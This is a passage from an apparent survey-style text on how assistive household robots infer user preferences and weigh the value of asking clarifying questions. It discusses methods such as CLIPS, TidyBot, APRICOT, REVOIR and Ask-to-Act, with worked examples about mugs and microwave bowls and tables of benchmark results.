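best action = the action r that minimises Σ P(g | a, u) × cost(r, g)

The sum runs over all the goals, and cost(r, g) is the effort still needed to reach goal g if the robot does r. The robot can be useful without being certain of the goal. It can start the coffee machine first, because that brings both goals closer. In one of the test puzzles, a player asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS chooses the door that leads to both gems the player might want.

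The formula includes the person's actions but not the robot's. If the robot counted its own behaviour as part of the shared plan, it could conclude from standing still for a while that the person had a goal she needed no help with.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 25 problems in a household simulator. In one, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to work out that she wants three of each. On average, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for a version that used only the words and 0.25 for one that used only the actions. Some problems had no single right answer, so a perfect score was impossible. In a separate set of 30 puzzles, the goals CLIPS inferred correlated at 0.93 with the average judgments of 100 people. GPT-4V did badly on the same puzzles, but it is an old model, so its result doesn't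 show how current models would do.

Combining the evidence clearly works better than using either source alone, but the test environments were small. The household problems had between 6 and 12 possible goals, and CLIPS checked every one, which would not work in a real kitchen with thousands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that an assistant facing high uncertainty should gather information, as people do when they ask questions. CLIPS cannot account for the benefit of a question because it scores each action as if the goal will be known from the next step on, so asking would only count as a delay.

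### What the person has chosen before

A user's past choices might show which mug she wants when her behaviour in the moment doesn't. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that learns from a handful of examples where a particular person keeps things. The user says, for instance, that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model summarises this as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then applies the rule to objects the user never mentioned.

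The researchers wrote 96 scenarios with two to five storage places each, and tested the model on objects that were not in the examples. It put 91.2% of them in the right place. When it had the same examples but skipped the summary step, it scored 78.5%. With no examples, it relied on common sense and scored 45.6%, compared with roughly 30% for random placement. Rules written by a person raised the score to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from poor summaries. An older model did much worse on new objects because it tended to list the examples instead of generalising from them.

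On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of objects. Once the robot had located an object, the language model always picked the right container for the category it was given, and the failures came from seeing and handling objects. The language model was a version of GPT-3, so these scores are also out of date. In a separate study, 40 participants favoured TidyBot's placements over those of the best alternative by 46.9% to 19.1%, with the rest undecided. However, they judged how well the placements matched preferences shown on a screen, and nobody tested whether the robot had learned their own preferences.

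TidyBot's user has to describe her habits in words, whereas *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to have robots learn them by watching. Its test, Preference-based Planning, has 290 preferences in 50 simulated scenes. Of these preferences, 75 concern how to do a single action, such as how full to pour a cup, 135 concern mostly where things go, and 80 concern the order of tasks. Each of the 5,000 test cases has a new scene and, typically, three recordings of the user doing related tasks elsewhere. In this first version, the recordings came with labels naming the preference. GPT-4, which read a written log of the actions, named the right preference in 77.34% of cases. GPT-4V, which watched the video, did so in 42.99%, and newer models have since outperformed both.

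In *Inferring the Unspoken*, the same group removed the labels and split the robot's job into two steps:

1. Name the preference S that is most probable given the recordings, the instruction and the current scene: Ŝ = argmax P(S | recordings, instruction, scene).
2. Find the plan A that is most probable given that preference: Â = argmax P(A | instruction, Ŝ, scene).

In the second step, the robot plans from a single sentence stating what it has learned about the user, such as "wash fruit before eating", rather than from the recordings. A mistake in that sentence will spoil the plan, but the user can read the sentence and correct it.

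GPT-5.5 named the right preference in 85.25% of cases when given a perfect written log, and in 50.36% without the recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, scored 57.69% with the recordings and 23.10% without. Xu and colleagues then measured planning error by counting the actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the robot's plan into the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 actions for placement preferences and 36 for task order.

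| Model and type of preference | Plans straight from the recordings | Names the preference first | Receives the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, placement | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, order | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

The models planned almost perfectly when given the user's true placement preference, so most of their errors on these tasks came from failing to work out what the user wanted. Having the models name the preference first cut the error by about half or more. Much of that gain came just from telling the model to think about preferences. Gemini's overall error fell from 16.62 to 10.14 when it did so without writing the preference down, and to 8.43 when it wrote the preference down.

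These results support the case for inference less strongly than the headline figures suggest. The prompt lists all the possible preferences, so the model only has to choose among them, but a robot in a real home would have no such list. On placement preferences, GPT-5.5 scored 82.01% without seeing the user and 92.48% after watching her, so many of the "personal" preferences in the test are probably close to what most people do. The recordings mattered far more for task order, where they raised GPT-5.5's score from 18.71% to 78.01%. The main experiments also leave out preferences about single actions, which resemble the choice between two mugs.

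Comparisons with older models also need care. Five of these models have the same scores in the main results of both the 2025 and 2026 papers, although the recordings are labelled in one paper and unlabelled in the other.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models could apply a preference seen in one room to a different room. For task order, GPT-5.5 scored 86.90% when the room stayed the same and 78.01% when it changed. Gemini, which had to watch video, fell from 68.21% to 52.10%. For placement preferences, both models did almost as well in a different room. The researchers conclude that models working from video partly tie a habit to the room where they saw it. In each test, the researchers gave the models relevant recordings, whereas a household robot would have to find them among months of memories.

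### When several preferences fit the same behaviour

The main objection to inference is that behaviour rarely fits just one preference. In TidyBot's example, the user put a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and two dark shirts in the closet. The language model concluded that she sorts clothes by colour, and it put a pair of black socks in the closet. But she may keep all her socks in the drawer and sort only her shirts by colour. Both rules fit all four examples, but they lead to different places for the black socks. The mug in the sink is also ambiguous, because the user may be about to rinse it for her coffee.

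Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) reply in *APRICOT* that the robot should consider several explanations of the user's behavior and ask only when it needs to choose between them. Their robot puts groceries in a refrigerator after seeing two demonstrations of how the user does it.

1. A language model writes five different preferences that all fit the demonstrations, and each starts with a probability of one fifth.
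2. The robot makes a plan for each preference and scores every plan under all five. A plan's disadvantage under a preference is how far it falls short of the best plan for that preference.
3. If some plan has an average disadvantage of 0.07 or less, weighted by the probabilities, the robot stops asking and uses that plan.
4. Otherwise the language model writes 20 yes-or-no questions, two for each pair of preferences. The robot asks the one with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the preferences.
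5. The answer changes the probabilities, and the robot returns to step 3.

Suppose the robot has twice seen its user, alone in the morning, drink coffee from the ceramic mug. Five rules would fit: she uses the ceramic mug

- for everything
- for hot drinks only
- for coffee only
- in the mornings only
- when she has no guests.

If she orders another coffee the next morning, again alone, all five rules lead to the ceramic mug. The robot pours without asking, even though it doesn't know which rule is right.

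If she is alone and orders tea in the afternoon, three rules select the ceramic mug and two select the glass one. A plan that uses the ceramic mug fails completely under two of the five rules, so its average disadvantage is 0.4 and the robot has to ask. Asking "Do you only use the ceramic mug in the mornings?" separates one rule from the other four and gives the robot 0.72 bits of information. Asking "Would you like the ceramic mug for afternoon tea?" separates three rules from two and gives it 0.97 bits, so the robot asks that instead. If she says yes, the three remaining rules all select the ceramic mug, so the robot stops asking.

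However, a question can have high information gain without helping the robot carry out the order. "Would you use the ceramic mug for iced water in the morning?" also separates three rules from two and gains 0.97 bits, but whatever she answers, the remaining rules still differ on her tea. APRICOT reduces this risk by showing the language model the current task and plans when it writes the questions, but the formula itself does not take the order into account.

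In 100 simulated test cases, APRICOT identified a preference equivalent to the user's in 58% and asked 2.15 questions on average. A version of TidyBot's method, which never asked questions, succeeded in 35%. Asking more questions did not guarantee better results. A language model that ran the whole conversation itself asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT but succeeded in only 39%. It tended to go through every possible preference for one kind of food until it ran out of questions. Another version, which started from a set of candidate preferences but left the rest to the language model, succeeded in 43%. In one case, it misread the answer "no" and picked the wrong candidate.

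The simulated user was a language model that knew its own preference and answered accordingly, so the questions might be less effective with a person who has never thought about how to arrange her refrigerator. APRICOT also depends on the user's real rule being among its five candidates. If it isn't, the questions can only lead the robot to the least bad of the five. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding new candidates as the answers come in.

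APRICOT drops the strongest form of the view, that a good robot would not need to ask, but keeps the idea that a robot should first use what it has seen. KnowNo counts the plausible next steps, whereas APRICOT looks for a plan that would suit the user under every explanation of her past behaviour that remains plausible. The robot can therefore act without asking in some cases where her preferences are still uncertain.

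### Preferences that change and homes with several people

Most of these methods treat a preference as fixed. TidyBot collects its examples before it starts cleaning, and in Preference-based Planning the user's habits stay the same between the recordings and the test. A real user's belongings and habits may change, for example if they buy a new mug or give up coffee.

A robot that weighs all past choices equally will be slow to notice when the user's preference changes. Suppose she is four times as likely to choose the mug she prefers as the other one. Each morning she chooses the ceramic mug multiplies the odds that she prefers it by four, and each morning she chooses the glass mug divides them by four. After 30 mornings with the ceramic mug, she would have to choose the glass one 30 times before the robot rated the two equally likely to be her preference. The robot can give old choices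 less weight, but then it also forgets habits that have not changed, such as what she drinks from at Christmas.

Acting on an assumed preference also removes evidence about what the user wants. Once the robot pours the coffee every morning, the user no longer picks a mug, and she may put up with the wrong one rather than complain. The rule in CLIPS that the robot's own actions don't count as evidence is important here, because without it the robot could treat the 30 times it chose a ceramic mug as proof that she likes them.

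A change in the home can also look like a change in what the user wants. In one of APRICOT's trials, the user wanted her drinks kept together, then moved them to the right side of the top shelf while the robot was working. The robot had learned to keep drinks together rather than to put them in a fixed spot, so it could place the remaining drinks next to the ones she had moved. If she had moved them because she now wanted drinks on the right, the robot would have done the same thing that day but made a mistake the next time the shelf was empty.

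Inferring preferences is harder in homes with more than one person, and none of these studies tests two users with different tastes in the same house. Housekeep comes closest, but it settles disagreements by majority vote among strangers. That works for a test, but a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two people about where the fruit goes. If a robot learns from everything it sees in a shared kitchen, where one person uses a ceramic mug and another a glass one, it may treat them as a single user with no preference.

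Keeping a separate record for each person would help with the mugs if the robot can tell who is speaking and whom the coffee is for. But the refrigerator can have only one arrangement at a time, so a robot that inferred both people's preferences perfectly might still not know whose to follow.

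## The case for asking only when the answer is worth its cost

When a robot can't infer which mug its user wants, it has to decide whether the choice is worth a question. A robot using KnowNo would ask, because two options remain. But coffee in the wrong mug is a minor inconvenience, and answering a question is also a burden on the user. Another group of researchers has the robot compare the two before each question, using the value of information, which is how much better the robot expects to do with the answer than without it. Decision theorists developed this idea in the 1960s.

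### Deriving the rule

Let θ stand for something the user might want, b(θ) for the probability the robot gives it, and U(θ, a) for how well action a serves a user who wants θ. If the robot acts now, the best result it can expect is

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

An answer y changes the probabilities to b_y, after which a different action may be best. The robot doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible answers to question q:

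VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The robot asks question q when its value of information, VoI(q), is greater than c, the cost of asking in the same units as the utility U. If the robot's probabilities are correct, the value of information is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer. The value is zero if the robot would do the same thing whatever the user said.

Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5 and a right choice carries none. In the first case, the robot has to choose a mug. In the second, the user wants a bowl put in the microwave, and two white bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one enamelled metal. The robot is not quite sure which is which.

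| | Coffee in a mug | Bowl in the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Ceramic mug, 60% likely to be right | Left bowl, 90% likely to be plastic |
| Cost of an error | 1 | 20 |
| Expected loss from acting now | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Value of an answer that settles it | 0.4 | 2 |
| Cost of the question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | Pours | Asks |

The robot should act without asking about the mug, even though it is much less certain about the mug than about the bowls. If there are two options, a wrong choice causes a loss of L, and asking causes a loss of c, the robot should ask whenever its confidence in the more likely option is below 1 − c/L. This threshold is 97.5% for the bowls and 50% for the mugs. Since the more likely of two options always has a probability of at least 50%, the robot never asks about mugs at these values of c and L.

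No single confidence threshold suits both the mug and the bowl. In the KnowNo example, a threshold of 0.30 would keep both mugs in the prediction set but only one bowl, so the robot would ask about the mug and put the bowl in the microwave without asking.

The calculation for the mug covers only one coffee. A robot that remembers the answer can use it for many later coffees, which makes the question more worth asking.

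### Why information gain is not enough

APRICOT, the refrigerator robot, chose its questions by information gain, so it could ask ones that were useless for the task. Choosing questions by the value of information corrects this. In the earlier tea example, three of the five equally likely rules selected the ceramic mug, so the robot's best guess was 60% likely to be right.

| Question | Information gain | Chance of the right mug afterwards | Value if an error costs 1 |
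|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like the ceramic mug for afternoon tea? | 0.97 bits | 100% | 0.4 |
| Do you only use the ceramic mug in the mornings? | 0.72 bits | 80% | 0.2 |
| Would you use the ceramic mug for iced water in the morning? | 0.97 bits | 60% | 0 |

The iced-water question has as much information gain as the first one but no value, because the robot would use the ceramic mug for tea whatever the user answered. If she says yes, three rules remain, and two of them select the ceramic mug. If she says no, two rules remain, and one of them selects it. In both cases, the ceramic mug is at least as good a guess as the glass one.

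Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that the value of information reduces to information gain when questions carry no penalty and the robot is rewarded for being certain rather than for doing the task well.

### Estimating the value with a language model

In a real kitchen nobody supplies the probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get them from a language model:

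1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible wish would reply, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received each answer, and calculates the value of the question.
5. If the best question is worth more than it costs, the system asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

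Dong and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, none of which involved a robot or a physical place: guessing which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, choosing a flight for a traveller, and shopping on a simulated website from a request with details removed. A correct diagnosis earned ten points, compared with one for a correct animal. The system matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition.

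One pair of games resembles the mug and bowl examples. In the diagnosis game, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence asked nine questions and got the answer wrong, while the value-of-information system asked four more and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information system had the right answer after eight questions, and no remaining question was worth asking. The confidence rule continued to the seventeenth question because its confidence was only 55%.

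The system did worst when questions were expensive. These are its scores with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical games together:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest penalty per question, never asking would have been better. This may be partly because the system picks the question with the highest estimated value. When estimates are rough, the highest one is more likely than the others to be too high, so the system asks too often, and each unnecessary question then carries a larger penalty. At the lowest penalty, 0.01, asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40 with GPT-4.1, slightly more than the system's 14.14.

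REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, works similarly but allows questions and answers in free text. In its question-answering test, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five possible questions, simulates the user's reply to each one under each guess, and scores the answer it would give after each reply. This test also involved no robot, and used questions with several readings, such as who played Santa in a film that has been remade several times.

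The second test, ADAPT, is closer to household work, though the household is simulated in text. An agent carries out cooking tasks, such as making an omelette, among more than 230 objects. The user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the agent is scored on the share it satisfies. REVOIR satisfied about half without seeing any examples of other users. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked eleven times as many questions. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59%. A planner that other researchers had trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

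REVOIR did better than the agent that always asked, so its advantage can't come only from deciding when to ask. Some of it probably comes from keeping an explicit list of likely preferences and planning from that. ADAPT is also a weak test of the trade-off between errors and questions. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, while satisfying every preference was worth 1, so almost any useful question was worth asking. Every preference also counted equally, so the test didn't capture differences in stakes like the one between a mug and a metal bowl.

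Giving a model more time to reason did not have the same effect as calculating the value of a question. On the question-answering test, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

### Mistakes that the user can undo

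How bad an error is depends on how easily someone can reverse it. If the user sees the robot reach for the glass mug and says "the other one", the penalty for the mistake might be 0.2 instead of 1, and a question about the mug would be worth only 0.08. Once the robot has poured the coffee, someone has to move it to the right mug and wash an extra one. If the robot microwaves a metal bowl, the bowl can start sparking before anyone reaches the microwave.

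If the user can correct the agent, REVOIR's estimate of the value of acting now includes what the agent could achieve after a correction, minus a penalty for making one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran their question-answering test with and without corrections. With the largest allowance for questions, a small model using REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A method that kept asking until its uncertainty fell far enough asked more questions when corrections were allowed, 9.9 instead of 3.9.

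With the smallest allowance, however, REVOIR went from 1.9 questions to 1.0 question and 1.2 corrections, so the user stepped in slightly more often. The simulated user was also stricter than real people. Volunteers would have accepted ten of 18 answers that it had rejected. Real users may therefore make corrections less often than the system predicts.

Robots benefit less from corrections than chatbots do. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that compares software agents with robots, lists irreversibility as one of five constraints on physical action and concludes that robots have less room to undo errors. A chatbot can also answer every interpretation of a question at once, while a robot with one serving of coffee has to choose a mug. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question this way, listing the actors from several versions, and its direct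 answers scored higher than any method that asked.

To assign a penalty to an error, a robot has to predict what its action will do. Only five of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined explicitly test this ability, so there is little evidence on whether a robot could work out for itself that the wrong bowl carries a penalty of 20 and the wrong mug a penalty of 1.

### Looking closer or calling for help

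A robot can also get information by looking more closely. The robot with two white bowls could move its camera closer. If this costs 0.1 and shows which bowl is metal, its net value is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for asking. Looking closer at the mugs has no value, because the missing fact is the user's preference, which the camera can't show.

Liu and Yang gave their robot arm this choice, but a vision-language model decided whether to look, ask or select without calculating the burden of each option. In four scenes where the object was already in view, the robot took between one and three new views for each question it saved the user. With the two books of the same title, it took sixteen, so looking was the better choice only if a view was less than a sixteenth as burdensome as a question. That may be true if the user is asleep, but probably not if she is standing next to the robot waiting for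 her book.

A robot may also understand an order but be unable to carry it out. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested a real robot arm that could act, ask a question, or ask a person to take over the controls. Its tasks included putting a cup in a bin for clean or dirty dishes and inserting a table leg into one of two holes.

The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. The model chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above". Conformal prediction then narrows the options, and the robot acts or asks as in KnowNo. If only "none of the above" remains, a person guides the arm, and the system learns from the correction.

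So the robot decides whether to ask based on the size of the set, without calculating how valuable the question would be. Yuan and colleagues still assume that answering a question takes a person little effort and that helping physically takes much more. They measure the share of each run's steps in which a person had to help, counting each question as one step. On the cup task the share was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot requested help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. On the table-leg task the figures were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26. The narrow lead over the watching person on the table-leg task depends partly on counting a question as only one step. A question that interrupts someone who is cooking burdens her more than one more step of steering an arm she is already steering.

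The questions improved the results. The cup task had 20 trials with clear orders and 20 with ambiguous ones. A version that used the model's choices without calibration or questions raised the success rate over the basic control program by 45 percentage points on clear orders, but by only 15 on ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and questions raised it another 15 points on the ambiguous orders, a difference of three trials.

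### Telling an agent how busy the user is

A user can also tell an agent in ordinary words how readily it should ask questions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with software agents in *LHAW*. They removed necessary details from computer tasks, let the agent ask a simulated user about them, and added a sentence or two about the user to the prompt. One version said that the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer its questions. Another, which is close to the value-of-information rule in words, described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, making reasonable assumptions about minor details.

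The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, in 300 trials for each version. The score is the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| Very busy | 124 | 56.0% |
| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working, but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

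The agent sensibly asked fewer questions when the user was described as busy, and the first questions helped the most. It asked the busy user 124 questions, which raised the score by about 0.13 points each. With no description of the user, it asked 62 more, which added about 0.11 points each. When the user was described as waiting, it asked 80 more than that, but these added only about 0.03 points each.

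How often the agent asked also depended on how much the missing detail mattered. It asked about once per trial when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times per trial when it could infer the detail and the user was busy. Pu and colleagues did not quantify the burden of an interruption, so their results can't show which description led to the best balance.

Models also differed in how much they gained from each question. On the same tasks, with nothing in the prompt about the user, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5, but being able to ask added 32 percentage points to each model's share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts.

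### When to ask

The rule so far compares asking now with acting now, but the robot can often do some of the work first and ask later. Researchers study this choice with assistance games, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as games in which two players, a human and an assistant, share the same reward. In the versions relevant here, only the human knows at the start what that reward depends on. The assistant has to learn this while it helps, so asking a question is a possible move in the game, with a cost and a best time to make it.

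In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues compare an assistive robot, which can act while it is still learning what the user wants, with a robot that finishes learning before it acts. In their kitchen example, a robot has to bake a pie but doesn't know whether the user wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and she is too busy to answer. The robot that has to learn first must wait or guess, while the assistive robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, and finds out about the filling when she is free.

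In a variation, the user wants apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms. The robot doesn't know whether she wants wormy apples in the compost or the bin. It asks only if it finds worms. A robot that had to learn all her preferences in advance would ask even if none of the apples had worms.

The same reasoning applies to a robot that starts the coffee machine before asking about the mug. Suppose using the wrong mug is a loss of 2 instead of 1, so that the answer is worth 0.8 and the robot should ask. If there is a one in four chance that the user will take out a mug herself while the coffee brews, waiting reduces the expected loss by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If there is also a one in ten chance that she leaves the house first, the robot would then have to guess, with an expected loss of 0.8 instead of the 0.5 for asking. This risk adds only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the expected loss, so it is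 better to wait. If she already has her coat on, the robot should ask at once.

Current methods only partly combine asking with acting. CLIPS, a planner that infers goals from a person's actions, can start with steps that suit several goals, but it doesn't estimate the value of asking a question. REVOIR does, but it looks only one question ahead and assumes that it will act straight after the answer. In ADAPT, it asked all its questions before it began to cook. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave the problem of mixing questions with actions for future work.

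The calculations also become very large. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where a player might collect lemons or gemstones, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. A kitchen is probably closer to the *AssistanceZero* environment, so a robot would have to work with a small sample of the possible goals, as REVOIR does with its five guesses.

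### Who sets the costs

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it doesn't require tuning a confidence threshold. Someone still has to set the costs of a question and an error, and the decision can depend heavily on those numbers. For example, if the cost of the question about the mug is set at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the robot should ask.

The studies measure the burden of a question in different ways. Dong and colleagues assign a fixed penalty to each question, so the tenth counts no more than the first, and they acknowledge that measuring the real mental effort is an open problem. REVOIR lets users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within the limit has no penalty, and the penalty then rises to 1 at twice the limit. This suits a chatbot that writes long questions, but it misses most of the burden of a household robot's questions,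 since "Which mug?" has no penalty even if it wakes the user up.

The cost of an error is harder to set, because it can also depend on something the robot doesn't know about the user. A user who avoids dairy milk may dislike the taste or have an allergy. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that dairy milk is fine, which leaves a 10% chance of a mistake. If the user would only dislike the taste, at a cost of 1, the answer is worth 0.1 and the robot uses the milk. But suppose 5% of people who avoid dairy have an allergy, and a mistake with one of them costs 100. The average cost of a mistake is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the answer is worth about 0.6 and the robot should ask. The rule can handle this case only if the robot accounts for allergies.

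The manufacturer would probably set the robot's default penalties for errors and for questions. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to penalize errors heavily, which makes its robot ask often, while a company that wants its robot to seem clever has a reason to penalize questions heavily. Users would notice how often the robot asked, but they could not easily tell which penalties it was using.

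### When the probabilities are wrong

In the bowl example, the robot's 90% confidence was accurate. If an overconfident model instead gives the left bowl 99%, asking seems to be worth only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so the robot starts the microwave. The true expected loss is still 0.1 × 20 = 2, four times the cost of asking. KnowNo compensates for an unreliable model by asking more often, but the value-of-information rule uses the model's probabilities without correcting them.

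Models can be least reliable where errors do the most harm. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in the animal game but less so in medical diagnosis. The value-of-information system still did well on the diagnoses, so moderate errors in the probabilities need not ruin its performance. REVOIR also held up when the simulated user gave unhelpful replies one time in five, such as telling it to go with its best guess, although its model of the user did not allow for such replies.

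Possibilities that the model leaves out are a more serious problem, because they add nothing to the estimated value of a question, however harmful the resulting mistake would be. Yuan and colleagues describe an order to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten sampled movements use the right-hand hole, the vision-language model strongly favours that hole and misses the chance that the user is left-handed. To prevent this, they have the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it evaluates the movements. In their tests, this gave the best balance between including the right options and avoiding needless questions.

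Another remedy would be to combine the two approaches by setting KnowNo's error level according to the stakes. For bowls in the microwave, an error level of 0.5 / 20 = 2.5% would keep the expected loss from wrong choices to at most 0.5 per order, the same as the loss from asking one question, as long as the user always answers correctly. KnowNo would need at least 39 calibration cases to use a level that strict. These cases would all need to be orders with similar stakes, because KnowNo's guarantee holds only on average.

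## Training agents to ask few and useful questions

The value-of-information rule depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, which is hard to estimate for a real kitchen. Some researchers therefore let the agent learn when to ask. The agent practices on thousands of ambiguous orders in simulation, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that turned out well.

The idea predates most language-model planners. In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) left an existing agent unchanged and trained a separate component to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help, balancing better results against the amount of help used.

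Telling a language model in its prompt to ask good questions may not be enough. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models tend to assume a user's preferences rather than ask about them. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a robot may rely on its user too much unless the prompt is carefully worded. Learning from human examples is expensive, because people would have to steer robots while holding conversations with users.

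### Fetching the right cup

Ramrakhya and colleagues built a task called Ask-to-Act, which is similar to the example of the two mugs. A simulated robot starts at a random spot in a furnished home and receives an order such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". The home has several cups, and the user wants a particular one. The robot sees only what its camera shows, so it has to search the home before it knows what to ask about. They used 63 layouts for training and 20 for testing, with 42 categories of object.

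The task has five kinds of ambiguity. The objects can differ in appearance, location, size, both appearance and location, or size and either appearance or location.

At each step the robot either picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table or picking up an apple, or asks a question. It can ask whether the user means a certain object ("Is it the red cup?"), whether the object is on a certain piece of furniture, or whether it is the large or the small one. A language model simulates the user, answering yes or no based on which object the user wants.

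The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a number, the reward, after each step and training strengthens the choices that bring in more of it. Another language model, Llama 3, prepares this reward. It reads a full description of each home, including the object the user wants, and lists the intermediate goals and all the efficient sequences of questions. The robot never sees these lists, but they determine its reward at each step:

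reward = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

The first four terms apply only at the steps where those events happen, while the robot loses the 0.01 at every step. Useful questions share one point per task, so if a task needs three questions, each earns a third of a point. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that would identify the object. With four cups of different colours on one table, the robot earns a reward for asking "Is it the red cup?" but not for asking "Is it on the table?", because the answer to the second question is yes for all four cups.

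The table shows results from the April 2025 version of the paper. The harder tasks also took place in new homes, but the robot had to tell apart more objects than in training, for example three or four instead of two. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the number needed.

| Agent | What it receives | Success, new homes | Question ratio | Success, harder tasks | Question ratio |
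|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | Written list of what it has found so far | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| Small model, supervised training | Camera images | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera images | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | Written description of the whole home | 96.2% | 2.3 | 94.7% | 1.9 |

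The supervised model learned by imitating about 40,000 successful runs by a scripted expert, which searched the whole home and then asked questions written by a language model. On the harder tasks, the supervised model asked fewer questions than it needed. The model that learned from reward asked more questions and succeeded far more often.

This doesn't show that current models need such training. GPT-4o is an old model, and here it seems to have struggled mainly with seeing and searching the home. When given a complete written description and some worked examples, it beat the trained robot and asked slightly fewer questions.

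The trained robot asked useful questions, but about two and a half times the minimum number. This is unsurprising because success earns 10 points and an extra question loses 0.05. Even with the small penalty for delay, another question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about two percentage points.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained robots that could ask one, two or four questions more than the minimum without a penalty. Robots with a larger allowance succeeded more often but asked more questions. They expect some users to accept more mistakes in return for fewer questions, and others to prefer the reverse. But each allowance required training a separate robot.

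### Why rewarding progress was not enough

A simpler method is to reward the robot only for completing the task and let it learn for itself that questions help. Ramrakhya and colleagues tried this, and the robot never succeeded. An untrained robot is very unlikely to find the right cup and put it in the right place by chance, so training had almost no successes to reinforce.

A robot trained with added rewards for progress, such as reaching the right object and picking it up, succeeded in 34.9% of tasks in new homes and 16.5% of the harder ones. A robot that chose at random among objects of the right type and then completed the rest of the task perfectly did better, at 37.3% and 23.7%.

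In new homes, the robot asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed, but it hadn't learned which ones to ask. Under this reward, a question earns nothing when the robot asks it, whether or not it is useful. The reward comes many steps later, when the robot reaches the right cup, so training gives little indication of which earlier questions helped. However, the full reward also gave the robot credit for searching the home, so some of the rise to 89.8% may have come from better searching.

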